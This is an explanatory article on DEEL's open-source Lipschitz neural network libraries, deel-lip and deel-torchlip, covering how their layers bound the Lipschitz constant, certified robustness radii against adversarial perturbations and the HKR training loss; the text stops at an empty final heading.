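# deel-lip and deel-torchlip: Open-Source Libraries for Lipschitz Neural Networks

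## What Lipschitz networks are and why DEEL built software for them

deel-lip and deel-torchlip are open-source Python libraries for building and training Lipschitz neural networks: networks whose output cannot change faster than a set multiple of the change in their input. deel-lip is for users of Keras and TensorFlow, deel-torchlip for users of PyTorch. Both come from DEEL (DEpendable and Explainable Learning), a French and Québécois research project based in Toulouse and Montreal. Both carry the MIT licence, under which anyone may use, alter and sell the code.

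The packages mostly provide replacement layers. A PyTorch user stacks the library's linear and convolutional layers instead of PyTorch's own, then trains the network in an ordinary training loop. DEEL notes that, with the PyTorch package, users can keep components that already respect the Lipschitz limit, such as ReLU, the common activation function that sets negative values to zero. Each package also contains loss functions (training objectives) written for Lipschitz networks. According to DEEL, the Keras package adds tools for monitoring the weight matrices' singular values during training. These are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal directions. Another tool converts the finished network into a regular one that runs faster.

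In return, each prediction comes with a certified radius, which an ordinary network does not supply. The predicted class provably cannot change within this distance of the input.

### Adversarial examples

That number matters because a slight change to an input can make a neural network misclassify it. An input changed this way on purpose is called an adversarial example. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides from the DEEL team, shows the standard illustration, in which a network labels a photograph of a school bus "ostrich" after noise is added to it.

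*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the subject to two independent groups. Battista Biggio, who also co-wrote the tutorial, and colleagues approached it as a security question and treated evading a classifier as a minimization problem. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named it. They also offered a first explanation by treating the network as a series of operations and bounding how much each one could amplify a disturbance. The bounds were very large.

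Random noise of the same size rarely does harm. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial perturbations take fairly little computation to find but seldom occur by chance, so a network can pass any number of tests on randomly noisy images and still fail on one that an attacker has altered. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, helps but does not fully solve the problem. The developer searches around each training image for the most harmful perturbation and trains the network to resist it, but the search is approximate and may miss the worst one. Other defences have tended to seem effective against the attacks known at the time, then fail against stronger or better-tuned ones.

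### The Lipschitz constant

A guarantee has to cover perturbations that nobody has tried, and the Lipschitz constant makes this possible. A function f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The double bars stand for the l2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which the inequality holds. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a German mathematician who stated a condition of this kind in an 1864 study of Fourier series.

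For a smooth function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope, up or down. The line 3x + 2 has constant 3. The sine curve has constant 1, because its slope stays between −1 and 1. The parabola x² has no constant over the whole number line, since it keeps getting steeper, but between 0 and 5 its constant is 10.

Suppose a network takes a portrait and produces one score, positive for "glasses" and negative for "no glasses", and the score is 0.8. If the network is 1-Lipschitz (its constant is at most 1), flipping the answer takes a change to the image of length at least 0.8. With a constant of 100, the same score guarantees only that the change must have length at least 0.008. *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2020), the paper for which the team built deel-lip, states the general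 rule that the absolute value of a 1-Lipschitz network's score is a lower bound on the input's distance to the decision boundary.

A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.8 spread evenly over all of them alters each by about 0.0036, less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. A change of the same length confined to a single pixel would show as an obvious dot.

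"Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier whose scores satisfy the Lipschitz inequality. The class label cannot satisfy the inequality because it jumps at the decision boundary.

### Why the libraries constrain each layer

Nearly every standard network has a finite Lipschitz constant (attention layers are the main exception), but nobody knows its value after normal training.

An upper bound is easy to get. Let a first layer g have constant L₁ and a second layer h have constant L₂. Two inputs at distance d leave the first layer at most L₁d apart, and the second layer can stretch that gap by at most L₂, so the outputs end up no more than L₂L₁d apart. The same step repeats through the depth of the network, which gives the product bound:

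Lip(f) ≤ Lip(layer 1) × Lip(layer 2) × … × Lip(layer K).

The Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix is the matrix's spectral norm, i.e. its largest singular value. ReLU and most other activation functions have a constant of 1, so the product of the layers' constants is the product of the matrices' spectral norms.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is often useless as an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant. Ten layers with spectral norm 2 give a bound of 1,024, but the true constant may be far lower, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next one stretches. For example, suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves the other, a ReLU follows, and the second layer halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The two layers cancel, leaving only the ReLU, which has a constant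 of 1, while the product bound is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs in sequence, the bound passes one million and the true constant is still 1.

Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, a result that *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) credits to Virmaux and Scaman (2018). This means it is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Wherever the same ReLU neurons are switched on, the network is a linear map whose slope is easy to compute. The exact constant is the steepest slope among all the on-off patterns that some input produces, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. With 300 neurons, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Clever methods can sometimes avoid checking every case, but the hardness proof rules out a fast method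 that always works, unless the whole family of search problems has one.

Verifying a network's robustness is hard even for one input at a time. Complete verification requires a program to either confirm that no perturbation up to a given size changes the network's answer or produce one that does. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Practical verifiers use approximations, but even these quickly become impractical as networks grow. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, a later DEEL paper on networks that label every pixel of an image, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) observe that even the most prestigious verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks with under a million parameters.

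Another reason not to measure the Lipschitz constant after training is that even an exact measurement could show that it is too large. I think the product example makes this easy to overlook.

Serrurier and colleagues' slides list cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, as one cause of vulnerability to adversarial attacks, because training on it increases the Lipschitz constant. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further just by scaling up its scores, which increases the constant by the same factor.

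The libraries therefore work in the opposite order, holding every layer to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 throughout training. The network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so it is at most 1 at any depth. Serrurier and colleagues call this the simplest way to make a network 1-Lipschitz. The correction to the weights is part of the forward computation, and the gradients account for it, so training optimizes the network under this constraint. The network's true constant can still fall below 1, and a network that varies less than the limit allows gives smaller certified radii than it could.

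Randomized smoothing is the main alternative to Lipschitz networks that also provides a guarantee. It classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and takes a majority vote. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and each answer requires running the network many times. In segmentation tests by Massena and colleagues, a Lipschitz network was about 600 times faster than smoothing at comparable certificates. They concede that smoothing performs better when plenty of computing time is available.

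### DEEL and the problem of certification

This speed and certainty appeal to the industries behind DEEL. According to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project*, the project took shape in September 2017 because deep networks had become good enough to consider for critical uses such as autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis, but there was too little theory about their behaviour to meet industrial demands such as certification. Work began in France in September 2018.

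Four bodies appear as operators in the DEEL copyright notice of the first PyTorch release:

- IRT Saint Exupéry, a technological research institute in Toulouse;
- ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute;
- IVADO, a data science institute in Montreal;
- CRIAQ, Québec's consortium for aerospace research.

IRT Saint Exupéry now lists a fifth institution, the Institute Intelligence and Data (IID) of Université Laval. It says the first phase, from 2018 to 2023, involved €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them from industry. A second French phase, lasting four years, began in January 2024 and includes robustness among its research themes. In December 2025, Massena and colleagues thanked DEEL's industrial and academic members and the state programme France 2030 for funding.

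The Québec side of DEEL has its own schedule. Thales, CAE, Bombardier, Bell Helicopter and public funders invested $6.7 million in its first phase, which ended in December 2025, according to IID's article *DEEL*. A second phase is to run from 2026 to 2031.

Engineers certify conventional software by arguing from its design and code that it meets its requirements. But a trained network has millions of learned numbers, and no single one corresponds to a requirement. François Laviolette, who led the Québec side of DEEL, told Université Laval (2020) that the project planned to bring together AI researchers and software engineers to see whether certification methods from traditional computing could apply to machine learning.

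A Lipschitz bound suits that plan well. It lets an assessor check from the weights whether a network meets one requirement, that no disturbance below a stated size may change the answer, even for inputs that no test included. The 2022 slides list "Meet certification requirement" among their conclusions. That is too strong, at least as a general claim, because the slides name no standard and an aviation authority would want to know more than whether a network resists small disturbances. In this literature, a "certificate" is a proven radius within which one prediction does not change. As Brau and colleagues stress, it shows that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a network that is confidently wrong about a runway stays wrong throughout that radius.

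### Where the two libraries came from

The deel-lip repository dates from May 2020, and the paper behind it appeared that June. Its six authors were Franck Mamalet and Thibaut Boissin of IRT Saint Exupéry, Eustasio del Barrio of the University of Valladolid, and Mathieu Serrurier, Jean-Michel Loubes and Alberto González-Sanz of Université Paul Sabatier in Toulouse. They presented the work in 2021 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

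The authors needed 1-Lipschitz networks for a mathematical reason as well as a practical one. Their training objective, the hinge-regularized Kantorovich-Rubinstein (HKR) loss, builds on a formula from optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. The formula involves finding the 1-Lipschitz function whose average differs most between two groups of data. Without the 1-Lipschitz limit, no such function would exist, because doubling any function doubles the difference. The experiments therefore required a library that enforced the limit, and the authors released theirs with the paper. According to package metadata in ecosyste.ms' *deel-lip*, collected in early 2025, the first packaged release came almost five years earlier, which fits mid-2020.

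The PyTorch version, deel-torchlip, came after deel-lip. The team mentioned a PyTorch version in slides dated 18 February 2022. The first packaged release, 0.1.0, appears to have been uploaded in March 2022 or later, because its upload record lists a version of the urllib3 networking tool from that month. DEEL describes deel-torchlip as the PyTorch equivalent of deel-lip, and the team asks users of either package to cite the same six-author paper. IRT Saint Exupéry and Université Paul Sabatier hold the copyright in the first PyTorch release.

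## How the layers limit the Lipschitz constant

In each constrained layer, the optimizer adjusts an unconstrained weight matrix, and the layer derives from it the matrix that multiplies the input. The constrained version of a dense layer, which connects every input to every output, is called SpectralDense in deel-lip and SpectralLinear in deel-torchlip. DEEL's *Example and usage* describes SpectralLinear as roughly PyTorch's linear layer plus two hooks, functions that run before each forward pass. The first hook performs spectral normalization, and the second performs Björck orthonormalization.

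### Dense layers

Spectral normalization divides the matrix W by its largest singular value, which the layer estimates by power iteration. Power iteration multiplies a vector by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. Each round stretches the vector most along the direction that W stretches most, so the vector turns towards that direction. The estimate is the length of the final vector after it is multiplied by W. DEEL stops after 10 rounds, or sooner if the vector changes by less than 0.001. The layer reuses the vector as the starting point at the next training step, because the matrix has changed only slightly.

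Suppose W has singular values 2 and 1. Division by 2 turns them into 1 and 0.5, which already satisfies the Lipschitz limit. But a signal along the second direction loses half its length, and ten such layers in a row could shrink it to a thousandth. Björck orthonormalization raises the smaller value by repeating

W ← 1.5 W − 0.5 W Wᵀ W.

This update keeps the matrix's principal directions and changes each singular value s separately, to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 1 does not change, while a value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999 over four steps. The fifth step changes the matrix by less than the tolerance of 0.001, so the loop ends. By default, the loop runs for at most 15 steps.

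The second step also corrects errors in the first. Power iteration can underestimate the spectral norm but never overestimate it, so the division may leave a singular value slightly above 1. One Björck iteration maps a singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³, which peaks at 1 when s = 1, so 1.05 becomes 0.996. Any starting value up to 2 is mapped to a magnitude of at most 1. Apart from rounding errors, a dense layer therefore respects the limit even if both loops stop early.

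Very small singular values are harder to raise. A value of 0.01 needs 14 of the 15 steps to come within 0.001 of 1. If all the others already equal 1, a value of 0.001 barely changes, because the first step raises it by only 0.0005 and the loop then stops. The network loses some expressiveness as a result, but the Lipschitz guarantee still holds.

In deel-lip, setting `eps_bjorck=None` turns off the Björck step, which leaves singular values of 1 and 0.5 in the example. DEEL suggests this to users who want layers that are "at most 1 lipschitz", for example, for adversarial robustness. The advice is a little odd because Serrurier and colleagues ran 15 Björck steps in their own robustness experiments, and without any, the limit on the layer's Lipschitz constant depends entirely on power iteration having converged.

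FrobeniusDense and FrobeniusLinear need less computation because they divide the weights by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, which requires no iteration. This norm also equals the square root of the sum of squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the spectral norm. For example, if the singular values are 2 and 1, the Frobenius norm is √5, and dividing by it gives singular values of 0.894 and 0.447. The two methods give the same result for a layer with a single output, because it has only one singular value.

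When a layer has several outputs, DEEL's default setting, `disjoint_neurons=True`, normalizes each output's weights separately. Each output is then 1-Lipschitz, but the layer as a whole may not be. For example, if ten outputs have identical weights, the output vector can change √10 ≈ 3.16 times as much as the input. The default suits a final layer that gives one score per class, but in the middle of a network it could push the Lipschitz constant above the limit.

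### Activation functions

ReLU satisfies the limit, but it can shrink the gradient during training because it blocks the gradient wherever a neuron's input is negative. For example, if the first of two neurons has a negative input, a gradient of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and its length falls from 5 to 4. If each layer halves the squared length, 1/32 of the length remains after ten layers. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot make up for this with larger weights, as an ordinary network can.

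Preserving the gradient's length matters because Serrurier and colleagues proved that their HKR loss has an optimal solution whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. To approach this solution, they adopted activations that Anil, Lucas and Grosse had proposed. One of these, GroupSort2, splits the entries into pairs and sorts each pair, turning (3, −1, 2, 5) into (−1, 3, 2, 5). This only reorders the numbers, so backpropagation reorders the gradient's entries without changing its length. The function is still nonlinear because the input determines which pairs swap.

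The libraries offer several relatives:

- FullSort sorts the whole vector. The 2020 paper used it in dense layers and GroupSort2 in convolutional ones.
- MaxMin, as DEEL defines it, splits each number into a positive and a negative part and so doubles the number of channels. (Other papers use the name for GroupSort2.)
- LPReLU in torchlip, PReLUlip in deel-lip, multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope between −1 and 1. It handles each number on its own, but keeps the gradient's full length only at the two extremes.

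The Householder activation is a more general form of GroupSort2. If a pair of numbers falls on one side of a line at a learned angle, the activation reflects the pair across the line. Otherwise, it leaves the pair unchanged. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later library from the same group, reports that the library's tests found a flaw in Singla and Feizi's original code. A scale factor of 1/√2 was missing, which made the activation √2-Lipschitz. A network with ten of these activations could have a Lipschitz constant of 32, even though its certificates were calculated with a constant of 1.

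Both DEEL libraries include a Householder activation based on that code. DEEL describes the torchlip version as adapted from Singla and Feizi's repository and links the Keras version to the same repository. It is uncertain whether either version shares the flaw. The Keras version may not, because DEEL documents its default angle, π/2, as equivalent to GroupSort2, and an activation that was too large by √2 could not match GroupSort2 at any angle. However, this evidence comes from a comment, and the angle changes during training. Users can check for the flaw by computing the activation's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, at a few random inputs and confirming that no singular value exceeds 1.

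### Pooling, centering and residual layers

Pooling layers shrink an image by summarizing small windows of it. In its tables for both libraries, DEEL marks max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, as 1-Lipschitz and safe to use unchanged. This is true when the windows do not overlap. The argument in the 2020 paper, that the maximum of a window cannot change by more than the window does, covers only one window at a time.

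The argument fails when windows overlap, because they share pixels. With 3×3 windows that advance two pixels at a time, a common choice in image networks, a pixel where four windows overlap can be the maximum in all of them. Raising it by 0.1 raises four outputs by 0.1 each, a change of length 0.2, so the Lipschitz constant is 2. If the windows advance one pixel at a time, the constant is 3. PyTorch and Keras default to non-overlapping windows, and DEEL's example network uses them, but users can choose a smaller step in either framework.

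The tables make the opposite error for average pooling. They mark the ordinary layer as unsafe, with a constant of up to √(pool height × pool width), or 2 for a 2×2 window. Serrurier and colleagues' own calculation gives a constant of 1/p for non-overlapping p×p windows, or one half for a 2×2 window. Ordinary average pooling is therefore safe, but its constant is lower than it needs to be, so the libraries' scaled version multiplies the result by p to raise the constant to 1. DEEL requires the torchlip version's stride to equal its window size. The libraries also include an l2-norm pooling layer, which keeps the gradient's length at 1 almost everywhere, and InvertibleDownSampling, which moves pixels into extra channels without losing information.

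Batch normalization divides each channel by its standard deviation over a batch of examples. A channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes ten times as sensitive, and this factor has no upper limit. The torchlip replacement, BatchCentering, subtracts the mean without dividing. In the trained network, this only shifts the values by a constant, which cannot increase distances. LayerCentering subtracts each example's own mean, which cannot increase distances either. DEEL's table for the Keras library lists no replacement for batch normalization.

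Dropout has no replacement in either table. During training it sets random entries to zero and scales up the rest to compensate, doubling them if it removes half. Both frameworks switch dropout off after training, so it would not invalidate the finished network's certificates, but training would minimize the loss of a network that exceeds the limit.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving x + f(x). If f is 1-Lipschitz, the sum can have a Lipschitz constant of 2. LipResidual instead learns a factor for mixing the two branches. Boissin and colleagues give the formula αx + (1 − α)f(x), with α between 0 and 1, for a layer of this kind in their own library. That layer's Lipschitz constant is at most α + (1 − α) = 1.

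### Convolution

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image and computes an output at each position. The libraries flatten the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel, then apply spectral normalization and Björck orthonormalization as before. These steps alone do not keep the layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1. For example, a 3×3 kernel whose nine weights are all 1/3 is already normalized, because the squares of the weights add up to 1. Yet on a uniform grey image, every output away from the edge is 9 × 1/3 = 3 times the pixel value.

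Normalization limits how much the layer can amplify one patch of the image, but patches overlap. With a k×k kernel, each pixel appears in up to k² patches, so the combined squared length of the patches can be k² times that of the image. The layer's Lipschitz constant can therefore reach k, and with zero padding, dividing by k always keeps the constant at or below 1.

Serrurier and colleagues divide by something slightly smaller. Pixels near the edge appear in fewer patches, so they take the average number of appearances instead of the maximum. For an image of height h and width w and a kernel of odd size k = 2k̄ + 1, their factor is

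Λ = √[ (k·w − k̄(k̄+1)) · (k·h − k̄(k̄+1)) / (h·w) ].

They concede in a footnote that this is not a strict upper bound, because an image may have high values in the centre and low ones at the borders. They add that it "behaves very well empirically". For a 3×3 kernel, where the strict factor is 3, the gap depends heavily on the size of the image:

| Image size | Λ | Largest possible excess per layer | Largest product over ten layers |
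|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 2.991 | 0.3% | 1.03 |
| 32×32 | 2.938 | 2.1% | 1.23 |
| 14×14 | 2.857 | 5.0% | 1.63 |
| 7×7 | 2.714 | 10.5% | 2.72 |

The gap is widest on small images, and pooling makes images smaller deeper in the network.

The excess occurs under this formula in the first layer of DEEL's own example, which classifies 28×28 images of handwritten digits. That layer has one input channel, 32 output channels and a 3×3 kernel. Its flattened kernel is a 32×9 matrix, and once Björck orthonormalization has brought all nine singular values to 1, the matrix preserves the length of every patch. If one interior pixel changes by 0.1, the nine patches that contain it each change by 0.1, so the output changes by √9 × 0.1 = 0.3 before the division. Dividing by Λ, which is 2.929 here, gives a change of 0.1024, and the layer's constant is 1.024.

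The example has four convolutional layers, two on 28×28 images and two on 14×14. Together they could exceed the limit by at most 16%, and certified radii that assume a constant of 1 would be too large by the same factor. I expect the true excess to be much smaller, or absent, because the later layers would all have to amplify the same disturbance as much as they can. The division often shrinks the output more than necessary. A kernel whose only non-zero weight is a 1 in the centre copies the image and needs no correction, but on a 32×32 image the layer still shrinks its output to 34%.

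DEEL's online torchlip source code follows the paper when the stride is 1. For larger strides it uses a strict bound, k divided by the stride and rounded up, so a 3×3 kernel with a stride of 2 gets a factor of 2. This listing appears to predate version 1.0. It is unclear whether later versions kept this formula, though DEEL still describes the last of the layer's three steps as dividing the output "by the Lipschitz bound".

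The function in that listing uses the kernel size, the image size and the step, but not the type of padding. torchlip also lets users pad an image with its own mirror image instead of zeros. The pixel diagonally next to a corner pixel then appears 16 times among the patches instead of 9. With mirror padding, the example's first layer would have a constant of 4 / 2.929 = 1.37, and even the supposedly strict factor of 3 would be too small. deel-lip avoids this problem because it accepts only "same" padding there, which means zeros.

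A user can measure the layers instead of trusting the formula. Version 1.5.0 of deel-lip added compute_layer_sv, which according to DEEL computes a layer's largest and lowest singular values, and compute_model_sv, which does so for a whole model. The same release introduced power iteration for convolutions. If any layer's largest singular value exceeds 1, the user can multiply the largest values of all the layers to get a corrected constant, then divide the score by it.

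To support a proof, the estimate of a layer's largest singular value must not be too low, but power iteration approaches the true value from below. It can also converge slowly, which *Lipschitz Constant for Convolution* (2023) mentions as the drawback of one version adapted to convolution. That paper develops an alternative called Gram iteration, which starts from the Frobenius norm, an upper bound, and repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose so that the largest singular value dominates. For singular values of 2 and 1, the successive estimates are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) extends the method to convolutions with zero padding and calls a guaranteed upper bound "crucial for robustness applications". Orthogonium avoids most of the problem by building convolutions that are already orthogonal.

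### Choosing the constant and exporting the network

Users can set a limit other than 1 with each layer's k_coef_lip parameter, and torchlip's Sequential container accepts a limit for the whole network. To limit a network of n layers to a constant k, DEEL gives each layer the nth root of k. For k = 10 and five layers, each layer gets about 1.585, since 1.585⁵ ≈ 10.

The normalization is necessary only while the weights are changing. After training, vanilla_export computes the constrained weights one last time and copies them into ordinary layers. In the torchlip listing, DEEL creates a standard PyTorch convolution and fills it with the final kernel, already divided by Λ. The Keras version has a related function, condense, which overwrites the stored weights with the constrained ones. The exported network gives the same predictions and runs as fast as any other network of its shape. An exported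 convolution keeps the Λ of the image size it was built for, so a user who later gives it larger images should recompute the bound.

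## Training losses, robustness certificates and test results

Once a network satisfies the Lipschitz limit, computing a certified radius takes one subtraction and one division. The size of the radius depends on training, because a network can satisfy the limit and still give every input a score near zero.

### From scores to certified radii

Take a binary 1-Lipschitz classifier f that predicts by the sign of its score. If an input x′ gets the opposite label to x, then f(x) and f(x′) lie on opposite sides of zero and differ by at least |f(x)|. They cannot differ by more than the distance between the two inputs, so

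|f(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

Every input with the other label is therefore at least |f(x)| away.

With several classes, the certified radius depends on the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Serrurier and colleagues normalize each output separately, which makes each score 1-Lipschitz. An input change of length r can then lower the top score and raise any other score by at most r each. The margin therefore shrinks by at most 2r, so the certified radius is half the margin.

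If the output vector as a whole is 1-Lipschitz, an input perturbation of size r moves it by at most r, so the top two class scores cannot both change by r. At worst, the top score falls by r/√2 and the runner-up rises by r/√2, which shrinks the margin by √2·r. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by √2.

Scores of 3.0 and 1.2 have a margin of 1.8, which gives a radius of 0.9 with separately normalized outputs and 1.27 with a joint limit. The joint limit also restricts the scores, which tends to reduce the margin, so it is not necessarily better. Serrurier and colleagues say this is why their radii are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who used a joint limit.

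Both formulas assume a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the constant is L, the correct radius is the formula's result divided by L. The convolution formula could let the constant of DEEL's example network reach 1.16, and a radius of 0.9 would then shrink to 0.78. An attack of length 0.8 might then succeed against an input the user believed safe up to 0.9.

Using the wrong divisor has the same effect. DEEL's *Example 4*, a deel-torchlip tutorial, trains a network with separately normalized outputs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. The tutorial first computes the certificates correctly, dividing by 2, but its plotting code later divides by √2, which makes every radius 41% too large.

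The tutorial also attacks ten correctly classified images with the Carlini-Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The changes it found were between 2.5 and 5.3 times as large as the certified radii. For example, it found a change of 1.29 for an image with a certified radius of 0.309. These results are consistent with the certificates, but they are a weak check because radii 41% larger would also have been consistent with them.

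### Metrics

deel-lip has included two metrics for certified robustness since version 1.3.0, and each now comes in a binary and a multiclass form. ProvableRobustAccuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size, by default 36/255, or about 0.141. ProvableAvgRobustness is the average certified radius. Depending on a setting, misclassified inputs count as zero or as negative radii.

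Suppose a binary network classifies three images correctly, with radii of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a fourth wrongly, with a radius of 0.3. Its ordinary accuracy is 75%, and its provable accuracy at the default radius is 50%. The average radius is 0.375 if the misclassified image's radius is counted as zero, and 0.3 if it is counted as negative. A few very large radii can raise the average, so provable accuracy is the better measure when the network must withstand disturbances of a fixed size.

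Both metrics use a Lipschitz constant supplied by the user, 1 by default, instead of measuring the network's. The multiclass versions divide the margin by 2 unless the user switches to √2. Dividing by 2 is safe whether the Lipschitz limit applies to each output separately or to all outputs jointly, but in the joint case it gives a smaller radius than necessary.

DEEL's reference for deel-torchlip lists no equivalent metrics. PyTorch users can compute the radii in a few lines, as the Fashion-MNIST tutorial does.

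### Building the HKR loss

The HKR loss starts from the Wasserstein distance between two classes. Picture one class as piles of earth and the other as the places where the earth must go. The distance is the smallest average distance over which the earth has to travel. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein (KR) formula expresses the same quantity through 1-Lipschitz functions:

W(P₊, P₋) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of E₊[f(x)] − E₋[f(x)].

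Here E₊ and E₋ are the average scores of the positive and negative examples. Maximizing the difference within the Lipschitz limit should help to produce large certified radii. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the difference, so Serrurier and colleagues shift the scores to put the midpoint of the two averages at zero, then classify by sign.

They found that this works poorly on the two-moons data, two interlocking crescents of points. The crescents are easy to separate, but the scores of the two classes overlapped. The KR term rewards a large gap between the classes' average scores and does not penalize individual examples on the wrong side.

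An example with 20 points on a line has the same problem:

| Position | Examples | Best scores for the KR term alone | Scores that classify every point correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 positive | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 4 negative | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 4 positive | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 6 negative | −1.5 | −0.6 |

Both sets of scores satisfy the Lipschitz limit, since neighbouring scores never differ by more than 1. The class averages are 1.4 apart in the first set, which misclassifies eight of the 20 points, and 1.04 apart in the second, which misclassifies none. The first set therefore has the better KR term even though it classifies worse.

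The HKR loss adds a hinge term:

loss = −(E₊[f(x)] − E₋[f(x)]) + α · E[max(0, m − y·f(x))].

The label y is 1 or −1, and m is the minimum margin the user wants. An example has no penalty if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least m. Otherwise, its penalty is the amount by which it falls short. With m = 0.4, each of the eight misclassified points falls short by 0.9, so the average penalty over all 20 points is 0.36. The first set of scores has a loss of −1.4 + 0.36α and the second has −1.04, so the second set, which has no errors, has the lower loss when α exceeds 1.

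A hinge loss alone would also separate the points, but examples that clear the margin no longer affect it, so it doesn't push the radii beyond m. The KR term does. In DEEL's *Example 2*, which trains a torchlip network on two moons, accuracy first reached 100% in the fourth epoch, when the class averages were 0.52 apart. By the tenth epoch the gap was 0.79, and accuracy was still above 99.9%. If m were raised until no example cleared it, the hinge loss would, with equally common classes, become equivalent to the KR term alone and classify just as poorly.

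Serrurier and colleagues proved that for any positive α, some 1-Lipschitz function minimizes the HKR loss. They also proved that minimizing the loss still solves a transport problem, but with looser limits on how much mass each point can move. In the ordinary problem with n points per class, each point sends or receives exactly 1/n of the mass. Under HKR, a point can send or receive up to (1 + α)/n. The solution can therefore give extra weight to the closest pairs of examples from opposite classes, which are the hardest to classify.

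Another proposition covers equally common classes in which every positive example is more than 2m from every negative one. The paper states that the optimal function then has no hinge loss, and hence makes no errors, for any hinge weight α of zero or more. This is too broad. In the 20-point example, points of opposite classes are at least 1 apart and 2m is 0.8, yet the optimum still makes eight errors when α is below 1. When α is zero, only the KR term remains, and that failed in the paper's two-moons test. The paper's experiments used a weight of 50, far above the values that produce errors in the example.

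### Two meanings of alpha

The two libraries define α differently. In deel-lip, as in the paper, it is a plain weight on the hinge term. DEEL sets it to 10 by default for multiclass problems, and DEEL's *Demo 2* uses 10 for two moons. In deel-torchlip, α runs from 0, which leaves only the KR term, to 1, which leaves only the hinge term. The training log in DEEL's two-moons example fits the formula

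loss = α × hinge − (1 − α) × KR.

In the last epoch, the hinge term was 0.0010 and the KR term was 0.7917. With α = 0.98, the formula gives a loss of −0.0149, while the logged loss is −0.0158. The small difference is unsurprising because the logged loss covers only the final batch, while the hinge and KR terms are averaged over the epoch. If α multiplied only the hinge term, the loss would have been about −0.79.

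A plain weight w therefore corresponds to α = w/(1 + w) in torchlip, and a torchlip value α corresponds to w = α/(1 − α). The paper's weight of 50 becomes 50/51, or about 0.98, and deel-lip's default of 10 becomes about 0.909. Torchlip's 0.99 corresponds to a weight of 99.

Copying a value without converting it can ruin training. Copying 0.98 from torchlip to deel-lip cuts the hinge weight from 49 to 0.98, just low enough to bring back the eight errors in the 20-point example. Copying 50 from deel-lip to torchlip would make 1 − α negative, so minimizing the loss would push the class averages together.

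### Losses for several classes and temperature

When there are several classes, Serrurier and colleagues give each class its own score, train that score to separate the class from all the others, and add up the HKR losses. deel-lip averages the losses instead. The scores share every layer except the last, so training them takes little more computation than training a binary classifier.

With ten equally common classes, 90% of the examples are negatives for any one score, and many are easy to classify. A sandal, for instance, is unlikely to be mistaken for a shirt. Of the wrong scores, only the highest affects the certificate, and several of the libraries' losses concentrate on it. CategoricalHinge (CategoricalHingeLoss in torchlip) compares the correct score with the highest wrong one. Torchlip's SoftHKRMulticlassLoss gives more weight to the highest wrong scores, and a temperature setting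 controls how much more. LseHKRMulticlassLoss uses log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation of the maximum.

In the Fashion-MNIST tutorial, the standard multiclass HKR loss reached 88.2% validation accuracy after 50 epochs. DEEL reports 92% for the soft version and calls this equivalent to the performance of unconstrained networks. The run with the soft version also used a smaller margin and a larger α, so the loss function may not explain the whole difference.

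Both libraries also offer cross-entropy with a temperature τ, which multiplies the scores before the loss is computed. Ordinary networks rarely need τ because they can learn to enlarge their own scores, which the constraint on a 1-Lipschitz network prevents. If a binary classifier classifies an example correctly with a score of 0.5, its confidence at τ = 1 is only 62%, so training keeps pushing the score up. At τ = 20, the confidence is above 99.99%, and training can concentrate on examples that are still wrong or close to the boundary.

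Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that for small τ, cross-entropy is approximately log 2 − τ·y·f(x)/2, which is linear in the score. Minimizing it is then nearly the same as maximizing the KR term and gives the same poor accuracy. Most software uses τ = 1 without showing it as a setting, and they think this is partly why Lipschitz networks have a reputation for inaccuracy.

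### Are Lipschitz networks less expressive?

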